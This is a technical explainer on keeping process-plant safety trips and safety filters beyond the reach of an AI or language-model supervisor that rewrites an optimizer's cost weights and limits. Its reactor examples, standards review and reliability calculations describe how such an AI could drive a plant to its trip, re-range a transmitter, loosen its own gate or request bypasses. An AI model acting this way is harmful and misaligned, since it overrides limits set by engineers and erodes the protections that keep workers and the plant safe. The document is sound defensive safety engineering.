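# Safety trips and safety filters that an AI optimizer cannot rewrite

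## Optimizers, trips and filters in a controlled plant

A chemical plant usually has two sets of automation. The first keeps temperatures, flows and pressures where production needs them, and on many plants it includes an optimizer, which is software that chooses setpoints or commands by minimizing an objective function under constraints. The second, called a safety instrumented system (SIS), rarely acts. It compares a few measurements with fixed limits and, when one exceeds its limit, closes valves or cuts power to bring the process to a safe state. IEC 61511 is the international standard for designing and maintaining these systems in process plants. Control theorists and roboticists have added another kind of protection called a safety filter, which is software that passes a proposed command if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

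Engineers have normally tuned the optimizer before operation and then left it alone. In a growing number of experiments, an AI system, often a large language model, changes the optimizer's cost function, constraints and setpoints during operation. The question is whether safety instrumented systems and safety filters still protect the plant when that happens. Design rules, reliability calculations and mathematical proofs show what a protection layer achieves if certain assumptions hold. Experiments, plant records and accident reports show whether those assumptions held in particular machines and plants.

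### The layers around a reactor

Consider a reactor whose pressure must stay below 100 bar. Feed enters through a control valve, and more feed makes more product but also more pressure. (The figures for this reactor are illustrative.)

The regulatory loops are the bottom layer. Each compares one measurement, such as feed flow, with its setpoint and moves one valve to close the gap. Model predictive control (MPC) runs above them. It predicts how the plant will behave over a future period, solves for the best sequence of moves, applies the first one and then solves again from fresh measurements. Its output here is the setpoint for feed flow. A supervisor above the MPC, either a person or an AI, sets targets without moving valves directly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the loops keep their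 structure while a language-model agent adjusts a small set of setpoints above them.

The loops and the MPC belong to the basic process control system (BPCS), which performs no rated safety function. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, companies install process control systems mainly for economic reasons.

Protection starts at 97 bar, where an alarm sounds and an operator can still cut the feed by hand. At 100 bar a safety instrumented function (SIF) shuts off the feed, which is called a trip. The SIF is a single chain of pressure transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve on the feed line. Each rise to 100 bar is a demand on it. If the trip fails, the pressure pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve at 110 bar. HSE favours such diverse devices because a fault that disables the electronics is less likely to disable them too. HSE also expects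 designers to count the BPCS as a source of demands, because if this control system fails more often than they assumed, there will be more demands on the trip.

### What the optimizer minimizes

At each step the reactor's MPC solves

$$\min_{u,\,s}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big[\,q\,(p_{k+1}-p_{\text{ref}})^2+r\,(u_k-u_{k-1})^2-c\,u_k+\rho\,s_{k+1}\Big]$$

subject to

$$p_{k+1}=f(p_k,u_k),\qquad p_{k+1}\le p_{\max}+s_{k+1},\qquad s_{k+1}\ge 0,\qquad u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max}.$$

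Here $u_k$ is the feed rate in tonnes per hour, $p_k$ the predicted pressure and $f$ the plant model. The weight $q$ penalizes distance from the pressure setpoint $p_{\text{ref}}$, $r$ penalizes abrupt changes in feed rate, and $c$ rewards throughput. The slack $s_k$ measures how far the pressure exceeds the limit $p_{\max}$, and $\rho$ is the penalty for each bar above it. *GP–RL–MPC* (Li and Lee, 2026), a paper on combining MPC with reinforcement learning, uses the same tracking and input-change terms for a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

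The optimizer is given a penalty for breaking the pressure limit because a disturbance can push the pressure to a point from which no permitted feed rate brings it back in time, and a problem with a hard limit then has no solution. Softening the limit in this way is the common remedy, and it need not weaken the limit in normal running. For convex problems, a theorem in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) states that if the penalty per bar exceeds the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective would fall per bar of extra room. Below that penalty, the equivalence may be lost, according to *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*.

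Suppose the pressure settles within one step at 40 bar plus 5 bar for each tonne per hour of feed. Let the setpoint be 90 bar, the limit 95, $q=1$, $c=120$ and $\rho=50$. One more bar of pressure goes with 0.2 tonnes per hour of extra feed, worth 24 in reward. Up to a constant, a settled step therefore costs

$$(p-90)^2-24\,(p-90)+\rho\,\max(0,\,p-95).$$

Without the last term, the cost is lowest at 102 bar, which is above the trip point. At 95 bar, raising the pressure lowers the cost at a rate of 24 − 10 = 14 per bar, so any penalty above 14 per bar holds the reactor at its limit. The table gives the result for five sets of stored values.

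| Limit $p_{\max}$ (bar) | Penalty $\rho$ per bar | Reward $c$ per tonne per hour | Where the pressure goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 120 | settles at 95 bar |
| 96 | 50 | 120 | settles at 96 bar |
| 95 | 8 | 120 | settles at 98 bar, with the alarm standing |
| 95 | 2 | 120 | heads for 101 bar and trips at 100 |
| 95 | 50 | 360 | heads for 101 bar and trips at 100 |

Raising the limit by one bar gains 0.2 tonnes per hour and uses up a fifth of the margin to the trip. Cutting the penalty from 50 to 20 makes no difference once the plant has settled, but cutting it to 2 causes a shutdown. In the last row, the supervisor triples the reward for throughput and leaves the limit and penalty unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only the constraints would miss the change. The program code, the plant model and the AI's weights are identical in all five rows.

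The reactor is a hard case because its most profitable pressure lies beyond the limit. *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint* (2020) argues informally that violations shrink towards zero as the penalty grows, but it assumes that the best steady operating point lies inside the permitted region. Under that assumption, the penalty matters mostly while the plant is approaching that point, whereas in the reactor it has to work all the time.

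With a hard limit, the supervisor could no longer change $\rho$ but could still change $p_{\max}$. The limit would also apply only to the predicted pressure. Li and Lee enforce hard limits over the horizon, but their predictions set future random disturbances to zero, so the real pressure can still exceed the limit.

### Writable state, and language models that write it

Writable state is every stored value that the AI can change while the plant is running, even if it has never done so. For the reactor, this may include $q$, $r$, $c$, $\rho$, $p_{\text{ref}}$, $p_{\max}$ and the feed bounds. It includes the model $f$ only if the AI has permission to refit it.

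Language models already have this kind of access in research systems. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites 17 parameters of a rescue robot's controller, including the tracking weights, the penalties on inputs and the upper and lower speed bounds. The new values persist until the next instruction, while the learned motion model and the solver stay the same. In simulation, the adaptive controller reduced an aggregate penalty for tilt, swing and shock by 42% compared with the same controller with fixed parameters. However, there were only three runs per terrain, and the fixed version did slightly better on the simplest obstacle. The team also drove the physical robot over four indoor obstacles.

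A driving experiment shows a risk of that flexibility. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) had GPT-4o-mini choose cost weights for a sampling-based relative of MPC. The model could adjust a soft collision weight, but not a very high penalty that applied once the predicted chance of collision passed a threshold. The researchers gave it two descriptions of a motorway merge. One asked for safety over progress, and the other said the merge was complete, with no immediate collision risk. Under their scaling rule, the second description produced a collision weight a third lower than the first and a speed weight about two and a half times as high. Applying the second set of weights before the car had merged led to a collision in simulation. The fixed penalty did not prevent the collision; it was one term in the total cost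 and depended on a forecast of the other car's movement.

Checking the format of the model's answer would not have caught a reactor penalty of 2. *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) counts a set of MPC weights as valid if it has the right dimension and its entries are finite and nonnegative. It uses the term "control-relevant hallucinations" for valid answers that control the system badly. Optimizers other than language models can also have access to the weights. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a policy trained by reinforcement learning varies the cost weights online but does not change the controller's model or constraints.

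In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) describe the general case as a fast control law whose parameters a language model picks every few seconds or minutes. They treat a wrong answer as an error of bounded size and reason that it disturbs the plant by a bounded amount. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem. Its usefulness depends on the size of the bound. In the reactor, an error of 42 in the penalty leaves the pressure at 98 bar, while an error of 48 trips the plant.

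This work also covers process plants, mostly in simulation. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management in Chemical Processes* (2026), for example, a reasoning model supervises a whole simulated plant. Official advice is more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control and advises operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop.

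### Four tests for a protection layer

A protection layer is outside the writable state if nothing the AI can write changes what the layer does. Verifying this requires checking who can write the layer's limits and logic, whose measurements it uses, which valves or actuators it commands, and which model it relies on. The independence rules in IEC 61511 partly cover these checks.

**Limits and logic.** The reactor's trip passes if its 100 bar setting is stored in a logic unit that the AI cannot write to, either directly or through a maintenance link. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems can affect safety functions by modifying software or parameters. In the robot controller of Gan and colleagues, a gate clips each proposed value to a permitted range, caps the size of each change and blends the new value with the old. The cap and the blending factor have the same symbols as two of the values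 that the language model may edit, so as written the model can loosen part of its own gate. The permitted ranges are not among those editable values. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a more conventional arrangement on commercial air-drying equipment, in which the agent has one path for changing setpoints and the plant's software applies absolute limits, limits on step size and cumulative change, and a waiting time between changes.

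**Measurements.** If the trip and the MPC read the same pressure transmitter, a transmitter stuck at 94 bar gives both a false reading. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables two layers that the designers assumed were independent. Modern transmitters store their own settings, and HSE lists inadvertent re-ranging among their hazards. If an AI could re-range the transmitter so that 105 bar reads as 99, it could defeat the trip without changing the trip's limit.

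**Valves and actuators.** If a trip closes the same valve the MPC uses for control, the trip fails when that valve sticks. HSE adds that a control valve may not be able to shut off flow properly, and that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. The shutoff valve should close on the trip signal regardless of what the BPCS is commanding.

**Model.** A trip set at 100 bar makes no predictions while it runs, although the engineers who chose that limit assumed something about how fast pressure can rise. Checks that simulate the future depend on a model much more directly. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) require every change that a language model proposes to pass a simulation before it reaches a laboratory web-handling machine. Another language-model agent fits that simulation to operating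 data, and the simulation is also used to design the controller. An error in it would therefore affect both the design and the check.

The relief valve is the best protected from the optimizer because it uses no software. A technician sets its spring, and the process pressure opens it. Its size, however, still depends on someone's calculation of the worst flow it must carry.

### Ending operation or correcting it

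In the earlier reactor example, with the penalty cut to 2, the MPC sets the feed rate to 12.2 tonnes per hour and the pressure rises toward 101 bar. When the transmitter reads 100 bar, the SIS closes the feed and production stops. A safety filter between the MPC and the feed loop, with its boundary at 99 bar, would reduce the feed rate to 11.8 tonnes per hour and keep the reactor running at 99 bar.

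To calculate the figure of 11.8, the filter needs a model of how feed affects pressure, and usually of how the pressure will change over many later steps. The proofs behind such filters depend on that model. If each tonne per hour actually adds 5.2 bar, the corrected command leads to 101.4 bar unless the filter detects the error from measurements in time. The trip compares one reading with one number, so this error does not affect it.

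Some protection checks the supervisor's targets instead of individual commands. This kind of check, called a validator, accepts or rejects a proposed action before it reaches the plant. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, built one for a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposes two purity setpoints to a linear MPC. The validator copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposal and tests the result against nine constraints. If the result violates any of them, the last accepted target stays in force and the column keeps running. Li and colleagues call their simulation check a safety filter, but it also accepts or rejects a whole change.

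Trips and filters also differ in what happens after they act. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is good justification, so after a trip the plant normally stays stopped until people find out why it tripped. A filter can keep correcting the same bad command for weeks. Unless it logs its corrections and somebody reads the log, the supervisor's altered penalty stays in place, and the reactor runs at 99 bar with the filter, rather than the optimizer's own limit, holding the pressure down.

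## What IEC 61511 requires of a separate protection layer

The reactor's trip has a limit of 100 bar and a required reliability. IEC 61511 sets out how engineers determine that reliability and how separate they must keep the trip from the control system. The current text is IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), which combines the 2016 second edition with an amendment. IEC (2026) still includes it in the set of parts published in February 2026.

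### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Under clause 8, a team first carries out a hazard and risk analysis. For each hazardous event, the team records the causes, consequences and likelihood, covering start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal running. The team also records its assumptions. The first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted as *Functional safety* (2009), explicitly lists probable demand rates among them.

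Clause 9 covers how the team divides the necessary risk reduction among the protection layers. The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one scenario at a time and multiplies the frequency of its initiating cause by the probability that each independent layer fails. Suppose that a control failure holds the reactor's feed too high once in ten years. The operator fails to deal with the 97 bar alarm one time in ten, the relief valve fails one time in a hundred, and the company tolerates a burst vessel at most once in two million years. (These figures are illustrative too.) Then

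$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times P \le 5\times10^{-7}\ \text{per year},\qquad\text{so}\qquad P \le 0.005.$$

Here $P$ is the trip's PFDavg, the average probability that it fails when a demand comes. A value of 0.005 falls in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which runs from 0.001 to 0.01. SIL 1 covers 0.01 to 0.1, and SIL 3 covers 0.0001 to 0.001. The engineers then write a specification that includes the trip point, response time, test interval and assumed demand rate, and they design the SIF to meet it.

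A SIL on paper is a target, and compliance with the standard shows what the designers intended. Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis, describes how much a plant can differ from its documents. He has contributed since 1994 to ISA 84, one of the committees that develop the standard. At one refinery, a consultant's calculation assumed a full test of a shutoff valve every six months, but the unit shut down only once in four years. Marszal has also found many finished systems whose calculations took credit for the transmitters' self-diagnosis, even though the logic unit did nothing when a transmitter reported a fault.

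The AI cannot reach two of the four factors in the reactor's LOPA: the relief valve and, if the separation holds, the trip. The other two, the control failure and the alarm, both belong to the BPCS.

### Separation and its exceptions

Under clause 11.2.4, a company that does not qualify its BPCS to the standard must make the SIS separate from and independent of the BPCS, but only as far as needed to preserve the SIS's integrity. Notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange operating information and even share devices, as long as a BPCS failure cannot defeat the trip. Marszal calls this backpedalling and warns that later clauses weaken the separation further.

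Clause 11.2.10 covers the most dangerous kind of sharing, in which one faulty device both creates a demand and stops the trip from meeting it. The shared transmitter stuck at 94 bar does this, because the MPC keeps adding feed to reach its limit of 95 bar. So does a shared feed valve that sticks open. The clause prohibits such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Marszal expects this analysis to use a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how component failures combine into an accident.

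These rules concern failures, and an AI that re-ranges a healthy transmitter has not caused a failure in the ordinary sense. A more relevant note in the 2003 edition defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of a non-safety function nor programming access to that function's software can cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. The committee wrote the note for non-safety functions that run inside the SIS, but the same test suits an AI outside it.

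Because separate devices can still fail together, clause 9.4 requires an assessment of common-cause failures between protection layers, and between those layers and the BPCS. The assessment must cover independence, diversity and physical separation. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal describes how process fluid can plug two flow transmitters at the same time, even though each has its own connection to the pipe. Deposits can also plug a relief valve.

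People often mistake a backup controller for a separate protection layer. A hot standby takes over when the main controller detects its own failure, but the two share firmware, diagnostics and a backplane, so they don't count as independent under a note to clause 9.3.5. If the standby also inherits the AI's latest cost weights, it will drive the reactor towards 101 bar just as the main controller did.

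### Bypasses, attacks and changes

Technicians sometimes need to bypass a SIF to test or repair it, and operators need to reset it after a trip. Marszal says bypasses and resets are the two signals that routinely cross between the SIS and the BPCS, and he classes an accidental bypass as a dangerous failure. The safety requirements must therefore specify how each bypass will be cleared. An AI that works through an operator's account may have permission to request a bypass, or to restart the reactor after a trip that its own settings caused. If both actions require a hardwired switch, the AI cannot perform either one through the account, whatever the account allows.

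Since 2016, clause 8.2.4 has also required a security risk assessment of the SIS, as Marszal describes in an earlier Kenexis episode. He co-wrote a method for it called Security PHA (process hazard analysis) Review. The analyst takes each scenario from the hazard study and checks whether an attacker could remotely cause the initiating event and disable every protection layer. In the reactor, an attacker might cause the control failure, move the alarm limit and bypass the trip, but could not remotely hold a spring-loaded relief valve shut, so the method would give this scenario low priority. If every step is open to remote attack, the remedy is a physical safeguard or a higher security level under IEC 62443, the standard for securing industrial control systems.

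The method applies to an AI supervisor with little change. The analyst checks what the AI can write to instead of what an attacker can hack. Marszal observes that an attacker who reaches only the SIS generally achieves nothing, because an accident also requires a demand on the SIS. The starting point is worse with an AI supervisor, which can create that demand with its ordinary permissions. Any stray access to the SIS then gives it the other condition for an accident.

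The rules on change are weaker for the optimizer than for the trip. The 2016 edition added a management-of-change requirement, and under clause 17 people must plan, review, approve and document a modification to the SIS before they make it. For BPCS modifications, a note to the same clause only suggests reviewing whether they affect the nature or frequency of demands. According to Marszal, plants generally do not require formal change approval for an ordinary control loop. Moving the trip from 100 to 101 bar therefore requires a documented review, but an AI may not need one to cut the penalty $\rho$ from 50 to 2, even though that change trips the plant. Part 2 of the standard, its application guidance, warns that uncontrolled BPCS modifications can increase demands on the SIS.

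### How much credit the control system earns

Companies need not build the basic process control system (BPCS) to IEC 61511, but if they don't, the standard limits how much risk reduction they can claim for it. Clause 9.3.2 caps the claim for any one BPCS protection layer at a factor of 10. Clause 9.3.4 allows one such layer per scenario if the BPCS caused the event, and two if something else did.

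In the reactor scenario, the alarm runs through the BPCS and takes the one credit allowed for it. The MPC's own limit of 95 bar earns no credit, so the calculation loses no protection layer when an AI raises that limit. But with the penalty at 8, the reactor settles at 98 bar with the alarm already on, so the next disturbance triggers no new warning. The alarm then no longer provides the factor of 10 in risk reduction credited to it, even though nobody has changed the alarm itself.

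Marszal's main example is a fired heater, in which burners heat a fluid as it flows through tubes. If the pump stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Shutting the burners off means purging and relighting the heater, so some companies delay the SIS trip and have the BPCS turn the burners down to a minimum first. When a pump failure is the cause, they may claim a risk reduction factor of 10 for the turndown and another 10 for an operator who responds to a tube-temperature alarm. Marszal's fault trees support the combined factor of 100 if the two layers share nothing but the control system's processor. An AI that can write both the low-flow threshold and the alarm limit is another component they share. If the pump fails once in ten years, the trip should be needed about once in a thousand years, but if one bad update disabled both layers, it would be needed once in ten years.

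Under clause 8.2.2, analysts may not assume that the BPCS causes accidents through dangerous failures less often than $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in eleven years. Most companies round this to once in ten years, which is the first factor in the reactor's LOPA. Marszal gives two reasons for this minimum failure rate. First, a control function with a lower rate would fall in the SIL 1 band for continuous operation, so anyone who claims that rate must design and maintain the function to the standard. Second, the minimum allows for human error in control loops that people change without formal approval. He finds it very pessimistic as an estimate of hardware failure, since a small plant with 100 loops would then have ten loop failures a year.

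That margin is much less reassuring for an AI that rewrites limits. Suppose it writes new values every five minutes, the interval Rosenthal used for the simulated distillation column. At 12 updates an hour, no more than one update in 1.2 million can send the reactor to its trip point if the rate is to stay within $10^{-5}$ failures per hour. If errors were independent, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a failure. Simulation could cover those hours faster, but it would test only the situations it includes.

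Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that gets a situation wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Technicians replace a broken transmitter, but a bad cost weight stays in place after the restart unless someone looks for it.

The floor is still sound as the lowest rate analysts may assume, but the customary 0.1 per year lacks support for a control system whose limits an AI rewrites. Analysts are free to assume a higher rate. If they assumed that the AI caused one dangerous control failure a year, the reactor's trip would need a PFDavg of 0.0005 or less, which is SIL 3.

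Alternatively, Clause 9.3.3 lets a plant claim more risk reduction for the BPCS if it designs and manages the BPCS to the standard. Marszal thinks this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every setpoint change would need management-of-change approval. That requirement would be even harder to meet with a supervisor that changes setpoints every five minutes.

### Guidance on AI near safety functions

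Official bodies have mostly kept AI out of the safety function. The December 2025 principles, issued by nine agencies, take this position on language models. The main technical document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which is a report rather than a standard. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, as with the reactor.

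*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains and applies the report's classification, which has six usage levels. At level A1, an AI makes automated decisions within a safety system. At level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and has no effect on it, because the AI is sufficiently segregated and its behaviour is sufficiently controlled. Existing risk reduction measures suffice at this level. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether engineers can use existing safety methods to develop and review it fully (class I), partly (class II) or not at all (class III).

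Their design is for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. One AI model estimates the rate of a leak and another forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit. At that limit, a conventional logic unit closes the valves and stops the pumps, whatever the AI has forecast. The researchers therefore place the AI at level D. They tested the accuracy of the forecasts on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, but the independence of the shutdown depends on the design. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same sensor inputs, so a sensor that reads too low could falsely reassure operators and also delay the shutdown.

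A supervisor that writes the optimizer's limits fits level D less well than the hydrogen models do, because it acts on the plant and can multiply the demands on the trip, while the models only inform people. Segregation protects the trip's logic but does not limit the demand rate. To limit it, engineers have to control the AI's behaviour, for instance with fixed bounds on what it may write.

The successor to TR 5469 is TS 22440, a series of technical specifications. According to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI but adds requirements for them. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, will give application examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

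IEC 61508, the general standard from which the committee developed IEC 61511, is closer to a new edition. Voting on its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, closed on November 13, 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. An earlier scope statement in BSI's draft of the same title names the three classes of AI technology and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for details.

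### Hazards that nobody listed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe, because accidents can arise from interactions among components that all work as specified. She treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including the people who run and modify it. Flehmig and colleagues cite three works that take a similar view of AI and argue that assurance has to begin with the whole system instead of the AI alone.

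A serious objection to relying on IEC 61511 is that a safety instrumented function exists only for a hazard that the team identified, in the plant as they expected people to run it. Layer of protection analysis likewise multiplies probabilities only for listed scenarios. Suppose a reactor's designers assumed that pressure near the limit rises by at most 1 bar per second, and that the shutoff valve takes 5 seconds to close. After a trip at 100 bar, the pressure would peak at 105 bar, below the 110 bar at which the relief valve opens. An AI with access to the feed-temperature setpoint then finds that hotter feed makes more product, and raises the setpoint. Pressure now rises by 3 bar per second, so after a trip it passes 110 bar before the shutoff valve has closed. The transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve have all met their specifications, but the last protection is a relief valve sized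 for the slower reaction.

Human operators can make the same mistake, but they tend to return to settings they know. An optimizer searches for profitable operating points, and some of them will be in conditions no hazard team considered.

Under the standard, the analysis should continue after the plant starts up. Someone who reviewed the hotter feed as a process change would have had reason to recalculate the rate of pressure rise. Clause 5.2.5 also requires the plant to compare actual demand rates with the recorded assumptions. The reactor's LOPA assumes that a control failure that the operator also misses will reach the trip about once in a hundred years. If that assumption were right, the chance of such a trip in the AI's first year would be about 1%, so a single one is good reason to reopen the analysis.

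Both checks have gaps. Counting demands gives no information about a hazard that has no SIF, because there is no trip to count. A team that needs days for a review cannot approve a change every five minutes, but it can review the whole range of values that the AI may write and have a gate outside the AI's control enforce that range. This is practical for two or three setpoints. The robot controller of Gan and colleagues has 17 parameters that a language model could write. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each, in every combination, would take 131,072 cases, and the worst combination might still lie between those values.

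## Reliability calculations: how more frequent demands change the risk

An AI that runs the reactor closer to 100 bar makes the reactor's trip act more often, even if the AI has no access to it. Each extra demand may come when the trip is already broken. The added risk depends on how long a broken trip goes unnoticed.

### How long a trip stays broken

A stuck shutoff valve makes no difference to a reactor running normally, so nobody may notice it. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, because only a test or a demand reveals it. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, and technicians test the trip at intervals of $\tau$ and repair whatever they find. At a time $t$ after a test, the probability that the trip has failed is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when failures are rare. Averaged over the interval,

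$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\lambda t\,dt=\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* treats PFDavg as the average share of the test interval that a function spends failed. Suppose the reactor's transmitter, logic unit and shutoff valve have a combined $\lambda$ of $2\times10^{-6}$ per hour, or one failure in 57 years, and are tested once a year. PFDavg is then 0.0088, and the trip is broken for an average of 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. The target from the reactor's LOPA was 0.005, which this trip would meet if it were tested every six months.

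### From failures to accidents

The usual estimate of the accident rate is the demand rate $D$ multiplied by PFDavg. An accident is any demand that the trip fails to meet, ignoring the relief valve for now. The estimate works when demands are rare. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, a 2015 comparison of modelling methods, covers functions with at most one demand a year and gives a usual range of one demand in 10 years to one in 10,000 years.

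King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows how the estimate goes wrong outside that range. In its example, a safety function fails once in 25 years, is tested yearly and faces 100 demands a year. The multiplication gives two accidents a year, which is impossible if each failure causes at most one accident. The first demand after a failure exposes it, and the plant then stays down until technicians repair the trip.

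A better formula starts from a single failure. If the trip fails at time $t$ after a test, the failure stays hidden for at most $\tau-t$. With demands arriving at random, the probability that at least one comes before the next test is $1-e^{-D(\tau-t)}$. The failure is about equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so the accident rate is

$$H=\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\left[1-e^{-D(\tau-t)}\right]dt=\lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right].$$

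The expression in the last bracket is the probability that a demand occurs after the failure but before technicians find it. When $D\tau$ is small, this probability is close to $D\tau/2$, so $H$ is close to $D\times\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}$. When $D\tau$ is large, the probability approaches 1 and $H$ levels off at $\lambda$.

Calculations of this kind go back at least fifty years. Mogan, Gray and Stewart (1975), in *Risk Analysis Applied to Flameproofing of Diesel Exhaust Systems*, credit de Heer of the Dutch State Mines with deriving accident probability from how often the hazard occurs, the protective device's failure rate and how often people inspect the device. King uses a rougher curve, $\lambda(1-e^{-D\tau/2})$, with the same two limits.

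Simulation supports the formula. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) reports a simulation of a protection system that fails once a year and is tested ten times a year. At 10 demands a year, the formula gives 0.368 accidents a year and the simulation gave 0.356. At 100 demands, the figures are 0.900 and 0.890, and at 1,000 they are 0.990 and 0.985. The formula gives slightly high figures because it leaves out the time that such an unreliable system spends failed or under repair.

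### One bar closer to the trip

In the earlier example, raising the MPC's limit from 95 to 96 bar moved the settled pressure up by the same amount. Real pressure fluctuates around that level. Suppose it has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 bar and rises through its mean $m$ ten times an hour. If the fluctuation is Gaussian, Rice's formula gives the rate of upward crossings of any level $L$:

$$\nu(L)=\nu_0\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \nu_0=10\ \text{per hour}.$$

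At $L=100$ bar, this is the demand rate.

| Mean pressure (bar) | Demands per year | Accidents by $D\times\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}}$ | Accidents by the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.33 | one in 350 years | one in 390 years |
| 96 | 29 | one in 4 years | one in 59 years |
| 97 | 970 | 8.5 a year | one in 57 years |

Moving the mean from 95 to 96 bar multiplies the demands by 90 and the accidents by 6.6. The AI has weakened the protection without touching it. But the accident rate is now close to its ceiling of one in 57 years, and another bar hardly changes it. (The last row is hypothetical, since people would have to restart the plant on the same settings more than twice a day.)

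The AI can cause the same increase in demands without moving the mean. If new cost weights make the control looser, so that the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.25 bar, the trip point is again four standard deviations away. Demands rise to the same 29 a year, provided the pressure still crosses its mean ten times an hour. *Existence of Minimum Upcrossing Controllers*, by Hansson and Hagander, shows that one can find the controller least likely to let a signal cross a level by searching over a family of quadratic cost functions. A good optimizer could therefore also choose weights that make the control tighter. If it cut the standard deviation to 0.8 bar, it could run the reactor at 96 bar with no more demands than before.

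### Two ratings for the same trip

IEC 61511 puts a safety function in low-demand mode if it faces at most one demand a year, and in high-demand mode if it faces more. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the mode determines which reliability measure engineers need. If demands are rare, a failure can stay hidden without causing harm, so engineers need the probability that the function has already failed when a demand occurs. A failure may lead directly to an accident when demands are frequent, so engineers then need to know how often the function fails.

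The safety integrity levels (SILs) therefore have two sets of bands.

| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

At 95 bar, the reactor's trip is in low-demand mode, and its PFDavg of 0.0088 makes it SIL 2. At 96 bar, the same hardware is in high-demand mode, and its failure rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ per hour makes it SIL 1. For a single-channel function, which has no backup, the SIL bands for the two modes match only when the test interval is 20,000 hours, or about 2.3 years. With yearly tests, any single-channel trip with a failure rate between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $2.3\times10^{-6}$ per hour drops one SIL when it moves from low-demand to high-demand mode.

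Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, point out that IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand mode and gives no guidance on choosing between them. A company could therefore keep using PFDavg for the reactor's trip. But whichever measure it uses, the standard requires a SIL 2 function in high-demand mode to keep working after one hardware fault, a requirement that doesn't apply to SIL 2 in low-demand mode.

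The boundary at one demand a year is a convention, and *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary" in its abstract. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, propose a medium-demand mode, which for subsea equipment might cover demand rates from once a year to once or twice a month. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, avoids the boundary by working with accident frequencies, as Liu and Rausand did in earlier work.

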